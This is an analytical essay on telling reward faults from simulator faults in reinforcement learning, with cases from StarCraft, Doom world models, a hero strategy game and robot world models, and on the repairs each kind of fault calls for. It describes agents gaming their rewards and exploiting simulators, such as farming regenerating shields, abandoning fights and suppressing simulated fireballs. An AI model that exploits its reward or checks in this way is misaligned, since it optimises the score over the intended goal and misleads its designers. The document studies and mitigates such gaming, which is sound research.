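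Under this definition, an observer could no longer classify a run by watching it, because two identical runs in the same environment could have different labels if one model had trained on the score and the other had not. The same researchers therefore use "specification gaming" for exploits after training, and acknowledge in a footnote that others use "reward hacking" for both. The distinction between training and deployment is useful, but it does not settle whether a fault is in the reward or the environment, since either can be wrong at both stages.

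### A line fixed in advance

The line between reward and environment can be useful even though it depends partly on designers' choices. The boundary between an agent and its environment is also a convention, and engineers can build working robots without agreeing on whether a motor belongs to the robot or the world, as long as each chooses a boundary and keeps to it.

The landing software's designers could decide before training that the state includes the stress in its original units, that the physics code produces this value, and that the scoring code may only read it. Anyone who followed these rules would then agree on whether each version of the overflow belongs to the reward or the environment. The theorems would also apply, because they take the states, the reward and the transition function as given.

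The danger is in drawing the line between reward and environment after finding an exploit. A company that sold a simulator could blame every failure on the customer's reward, and the customer could blame the same failures on the simulator's physics. When the score is stored in the state, both explanations might be mathematically correct.

Some comparisons don't depend on the line between reward and environment. In both versions of the landing, the violent landing is better by 20,000 in training, while the gentle one is better by 45,536 in reality. Moving the overflow from one part of the program to another changes neither number. Designers who only want to know whether training can mislead them can therefore compare the whole training problem with the whole real one, and use the line when they need to locate the fault.

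A convention is harder to write for a language-model agent, whose environment may include a whole computer, the internet and other people. Ludwig et al. and Gui each wrote one for a single kind of task by listing which sources of information were off limits. Their rules differ over memory, so the same behavior could produce a high rate of exploitation in one study and a low rate in the other.

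## Whether the classification predicts the repair

Dharna and colleagues offer a rule for choosing a repair. A flawed reward generally calls for a new reward, while a flawed environment usually calls for a bug fix or for a constraint that the designers had left implicit. If the rule holds, an engineer can tell from a label such as "simulator exploit" which part of the program to change.

### Two exploits in StarCraft

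Two of their cases come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which every unit in a small army is a separate learning agent. In the first, the designers rewarded agents for reducing an enemy unit's hit points or shield. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. The agents learned to leave Protoss units alive, let their shields recover and shoot the shields down again.

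Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points. Killing it straight away earns a reward of 150. An agent that stops just short of killing it and then shoots down its shield ten more times earns almost 650.

The game worked as its makers intended, so the fault was in the reward, and the rule predicts that the repair will be a new reward. A reward that counted each shield point only once would remove the incentive. Switching off shield regeneration, which changes the environment, would also remove it, but the agents would then train against an enemy that doesn't exist in StarCraft. So the rule predicts the better repair here, though not the only one that works. Dharna and colleagues mention that the exploit was patched, but not how.

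In the second case, the agents learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control". StarCraft's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over their units and fought the battle for them. Rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the agents play. The researchers then changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

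Dharna and colleagues classify this case under weak environments, but add that it would have belonged under flawed rewards if the researchers had penalised the agents whenever the built-in AI took over. They also classified the endless running in hide-and-seek partly by how its developers fixed it. The rule that the classification predicts the repair is therefore circular, because the classification already depends on the repair.

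A fair test needs a label that doesn't depend on the repair, and the two formal definitions provide one. Shield farming is a clear case because a true reward for winning ranks a quick kill above farming, the damage reward ranks farming above a quick kill, and nothing is wrong with the game itself.

Both definitions apply to the second case. A true reward that counted only the agents' own victories would rank a mediocre fighter above a deserter, whereas the training reward does the opposite. The training reward would also rank the fighter higher in a reference environment where the built-in AI never takes over. Either repair should therefore work, as Dharna and colleagues' remark implies. The penalty would probably do little harm, since no good plan in these battles requires leaving the field.

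### One reward, five temperatures

A cleaner test keeps a correct reward fixed and changes only the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, ran such an experiment with the video game Doom. The player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The reward in both the simulator and the real game is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

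Ha and Schmidhuber built the simulator from recordings of 10,000 randomly played games of Doom. One neural network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers. A second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die, and then replaced the game. An evolutionary algorithm trained a small controller entirely inside this simulator, and Ha and Schmidhuber tested the controller in the real game.

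In some early runs, the controller moved in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball began to form, the player's movements made it disappear, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually lead to situations unlike the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. The controller also received the second network's internal memory as input, which they compare to seeing inside the game engine.

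The second network gives probabilities for what might happen next, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the simulator chooses among the possibilities. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in real Doom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
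| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scores 210 in real Doom, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures did slightly worse than random. The one trained at 1.15 easily passed 750, the score that counts as solving the task. Scores varied a lot between games, but the improvement from about 200 to over 1,000 is far too large to be chance. The reward never changed, so the improvement came from the simulator, as the rule predicts.

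But the repair also made the simulator less accurate in some ways. At higher temperatures the fireballs move less predictably than in real Doom, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Simulated and real scores were closest at 1.30, but the controller trained at that temperature was worse than the one trained at 1.15. An engineer who knew that the fault was in the transition function, and tried to fix it by matching simulated scores to real ones, would have chosen 1.30 and ended up with the worse controller.

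At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the simulator also fails in a way that isn't really exploitation. According to *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, the simulated monsters fail to shoot no matter what the player does, so almost any policy survives for the full 2,100 steps. This makes the simulator nearly trivial in the sense of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, and the controller has almost nothing to learn from.

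Another possible repair is to stop giving the controller the network's memory, which would make the simulator harder to manipulate without changing the reward or the transition function. The controller would probably perform worse, though. In a car-racing task in the same paper, controllers scored 906 with that memory and 632 without it.

### Randomisation and pessimism

Raising the temperature makes it harder for a policy to rely on details of one simulator. Domain randomisation has the same aim. Designers train the policy in many versions of the simulator that differ in settings such as friction, mass or lighting, so only behaviour that works in most versions earns a high score. The method is closely associated with a 2017 paper by Tobin and colleagues, who varied the appearance of simulated scenes so that a vision system trained on them would work on real images.

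Randomisation can change which landing training favours without fixing the overflow bug. In the landing simulator, a stress of 65,536 overflows and registers as 0. Suppose the designers vary the aircraft's weight so that the stress of any landing changes by up to 10% in either direction, with every value equally likely. About half of the violent landings now fall just below the overflow, and the simulator records their full stress. Their average recorded stress rises to about 32,800, worse than the gentle landing's 20,000, so training favours the gentle landing.

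However, the policy could brake harder. A landing with an average stress of 75,000 always overflows, because even the lowest value, 67,500, is above the limit. Its average recorded stress is about 9,500, so it beats the gentle landing in every version of the simulator. Randomisation removes exploits that need precise conditions, but not those that work across the whole range.

A second approach, pessimism, discourages a policy from going where the model is unreliable. Two well-known methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, apply it when designers have only a fixed set of recordings and can't try new behaviour in reality. Both train several models on the recordings and use them to estimate where predictions are uncertain. MOPO then trains the policy on

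predicted reward − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL ends the simulated run with a large penalty when the models disagree too much.

MOPO therefore handles a transition fault by changing the reward, which contradicts the rule if we take the rule to specify which part to edit. The classification still matters because the penalty depends only on uncertainty about the model. If several models all predicted the boat race perfectly, the penalty would be close to zero and the boat would still circle in its lagoon.

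Pessimism also works for only some simulator faults. Learned models tend to disagree where they have little data, but ten copies of Feldt's landing simulator would all record zero stress. An engineer needs to know whether the simulator is learned or handwritten, and the label "simulator exploit" covers both.

*HaWMPO* (2026), a related method, trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable each imagined robot run is, and gives unreliable runs less influence on training. It outperformed existing methods on several sets of tasks in LIBERO, a robot benchmark. Its estimates depend on warning signs the researchers chose by hand, such as inconsistent depth, so it may miss other kinds of error.

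### A policy that stopped fighting

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, October 2026) contains the most detailed recent measurements. Kieto trained a neural network to simulate a strategy game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases. Kieto then trained a policy entirely inside this model, in simulated episodes of 1,400 steps, and used real games only to make new recordings and select the best policies. The opponent was the policy distributed with the game.

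At first, further training made the policy worse. In two runs, its wins rose to about 30 in 60 real games, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates. Nothing that Kieto measured inside the model showed the collapse. The simulated reward, for example, had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. Real kills and deaths fell along with real wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to avoid fights, because the reward penalised deaths and the model gave too many experience points for safe activities.

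Kieto tried repairs of several kinds on the same system, which makes this an unusually direct test of the rule.

| Repair | What it changes | Result in real games |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the reward for experience points and add rewards for tactical progress | Reward | Wins rose from 5.7% to 33.7% |
| Remove the penalty for dying | Reward | The collapse came about ten updates later |
| Retrain the model on the policy's own games | Transition function | 58.2% wins, against 49.0% with the old model |
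| Penalise actions that a trusted policy would be unlikely to take | Training objective | No collapse |

The first row fits the rule least well. The reward for experience was the game's own, and the fault was that the model gave out too much experience. Kieto corrected for this by cutting the reward, and considers it the largest single improvement of the project. The same step added other rewards, so the comparison isn't controlled, but changing the reward did successfully compensate for a simulator fault.

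The third row is better evidence, because Kieto held the training method fixed and changed only the model. The model had predicted the right number of destroyed towers on its original recordings, but on the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times too many. Retraining reduced this to 1.16. An engineer who tested the model only on the original recordings would have had no reason to repair it.

With all the repairs, the policy won 70.2% of 600 real games that were not used to select it. These figures are all for one of the two starting positions. The policy never won from the other position, but neither did the standard opponent when it played against itself. The full training runs were not repeated with different random seeds, so the exact contribution of each repair is uncertain.

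Some faults remained after retraining. Heroes in the model still died less than half as often as they should have, and the final policy lost 3.3 heroes for every enemy it killed. Kieto suggests that a simulator's weakness in one game mechanic carries over to the policy's handling of that mechanic, but notes that nobody has yet tested this by correcting one mechanic and checking whether the matching behaviour changes.

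### Exploits in other learned simulators

Robotics researchers report similar problems, and the name they give a problem doesn't always match the part they repair. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a robot that was supposed to grasp a cube learned to move in front of it instead. The researchers call this reward hacking, but they trace it to a world model that handled such movements inaccurately, and they fixed it by giving the model more training data. Someone who took "reward hacking" to mean a faulty reward would have looked in the wrong place first. This model also predicts the reward, though, so the world model and the reward are hard to separate.

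They are even harder to separate when the simulator is a language model, which can write the events and the score as one piece of text. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example from a text game. The player tried to dance in a closet, and the simulator replied that dancing was impossible there but added ten points to the score. The policy attributed the points to dancing. The paper doesn't estimate how often such errors happen.

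*WoVR* (2026) describes imagined robot runs in which small prediction errors build up until the model predicts success where the real robot would have failed. Its method starts some imagined runs close to the critical moment, often where the current policy has failed, so that fewer errors build up beforehand. This changes the starting states but not the reward or the transition function. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists shorter runs as a common defence, and the safe horizon discussed earlier gives a mathematical reason for using them.

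*Rollback* (2026) measures how a world model's prediction error grows over a run in a tabletop curling task. A fixed model's error almost doubled between the first and last quarters of the run, from 12.5 to 23.7. The error of a model that the researchers kept updating with the policy's real attempts rose from 10.5 to 14.5. Part of the updated model's advantage may come from having trained on the same attempts. The researchers also note that errors in the predicted movement change the score of an imagined shot. A transition fault can therefore reach the policy as a wrong reward.

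Exploitation is not universal. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task that requires swinging a two-part pendulum upright, and found only small differences. The researchers think this is because their method looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. In *PlayWorld* (2026), success rates predicted by a robot world model correlated at 0.88 with real ones, but that test, like the ranking tests described earlier, judged finished policies.

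As of late 2026, policies still exploit learned simulators, and a common response is to collect real data from the states the policy visits and retrain the model on it. This repair depends on the classification, since more accurate physics would not have helped the boat's designers, whose game already worked.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Some methods make no attempt to find the fault. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy that designers already consider acceptable, and penalise the new policy for visiting states and actions that the base policy rarely visits. For this purpose, they scale each policy's visit counts to add up to 1. If F stands for the new policy's scaled counts and F₀ for the base policy's, the distance between the two is

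D = Σ F(s, a)² / F₀(s, a) − 1,

and training maximises

proxy value − λ × √D.

Dividing by F₀ means that a given increase in how often the policy takes an action produces a larger √D if the action was rare under the base policy. Suppose there are only two possible actions, and the new policy takes one of them ten percentage points more often than the base policy did. √D is 0.33 if the base policy took that action 10% of the time, and 1.0 if it took it only 1% of the time.

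Penalties of this sort are already standard for language models, but there they usually compare the probabilities of actions, not visit counts. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulator of diabetes patients to show why this can fail. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, and that difference shows up in the visit counts.

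Their theorem says when the penalty is strong enough. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy. The true value is certain to improve if

gain in proxy value / σ > √(1 − r²) × √D.

The theorem's recommended λ is σ × √(1 − r²), so the penalty is weaker when the proxy correlates more closely with the true reward.

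They tested the method on five tasks. For four of them, the table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual penalty on actions | Penalty on visit counts | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
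| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The fifth task was training a language model, where the two kinds of visit comparison coincide. The new distance formula scored 16.94, slightly above the usual penalty's 16.81.

The penalty on visit counts beat the base policy in every row and prevented the large losses that came from optimising the proxy alone. But each figure uses the value of λ that gave the best true reward, so designers who can't measure the true reward would have to choose λ some other way.

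None of these five tasks has a simulator fault. In the grid world, for example, the proxy rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. Each task used the same simulator for training and testing, so the results show that the method works on faulty rewards but don't show how well it works on faulty physics.

The landing example suggests a problem with the formula, which removes the penalty when the only fault is in the simulator. The proxy and the true reward are identical there, so r is 1 and the recommended λ is zero.

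Designers could use a positive λ anyway. If the base policy never brakes violently, F₀ is zero for violent braking, and D is infinite for any policy that does it. Training would then produce only gentle landings, even though nobody had found the overflow. But if the base policy brakes violently in 1% of landings, a policy that always does so gains 19,800 in the simulator and has a √D of about 9.95, so the penalty outweighs the gain only if λ is above 1,990. In this example σ is also 1,990, and the λ given by the theorem is never larger than σ.

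The last repair in Kieto's table comes closest to a test on a simulator fault. It used the older kind of penalty, on action probabilities, with a fixed weight. It prevented a collapse that came largely from errors in the model, so staying close to a trusted policy can work when the physics is wrong. The repair didn't require knowing where the fault was, but it relied on results from real games, which Kieto used to choose the trusted policy and to replace it whenever a new one did clearly better.

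### What engineers have to know first

Repairs differ in how much engineers must find out before they can use them.

| Repair | What the engineers need to know first |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the reward | Which behaviour it wrongly favours |
| Fix a bug in the physics code | Which part of the code is wrong |
| Retrain a learned simulator | That the simulator is at fault, with real recordings of the policy's behaviour |
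| Randomise the simulator | Which of its settings are uncertain |
| Penalise uncertain predictions | How to recognise where the model is unreliable |
| Stay close to a trusted policy | Which policy is acceptable in reality |

Only the last repair is fully independent of the classification, and it limits the damage without removing the fault. In the pandemic task, the penalty on visit counts improved the true reward from −12.26 to −11.17, but training on the correct reward reached −2.65. To get that larger improvement, designers have to find out what was wrong with the reward.

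Engineers can also classify a fault before repairing it, which avoids the circularity in the StarCraft case. Zhou and colleagues did this for the cans that flew out of baskets. Their software replays an episode with the same robot commands and test for success, but changes one setting in the physics engine. If the result changes, the physics was responsible for the original result. One policy failed in 23 of 90 episodes, and the simulator ejected the can in 21 of those. In the replays, the researchers limited how fast the engine could push overlapping objects apart, and 18 of the failures became successes.

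The same limit worked poorly as a permanent repair. When the researchers left it on for new episodes, the policy's success rate on a similar task, placing an object in a basket, fell from 87.5% to 50%. Lowering the threshold that produced the false contacts was a better repair. In the benchmark's scripted demonstrations of the can task, it reduced the number of episodes with an ejection from 18 to 1. Both repairs change the transition function, so the researchers could not have used the classification to choose between them.
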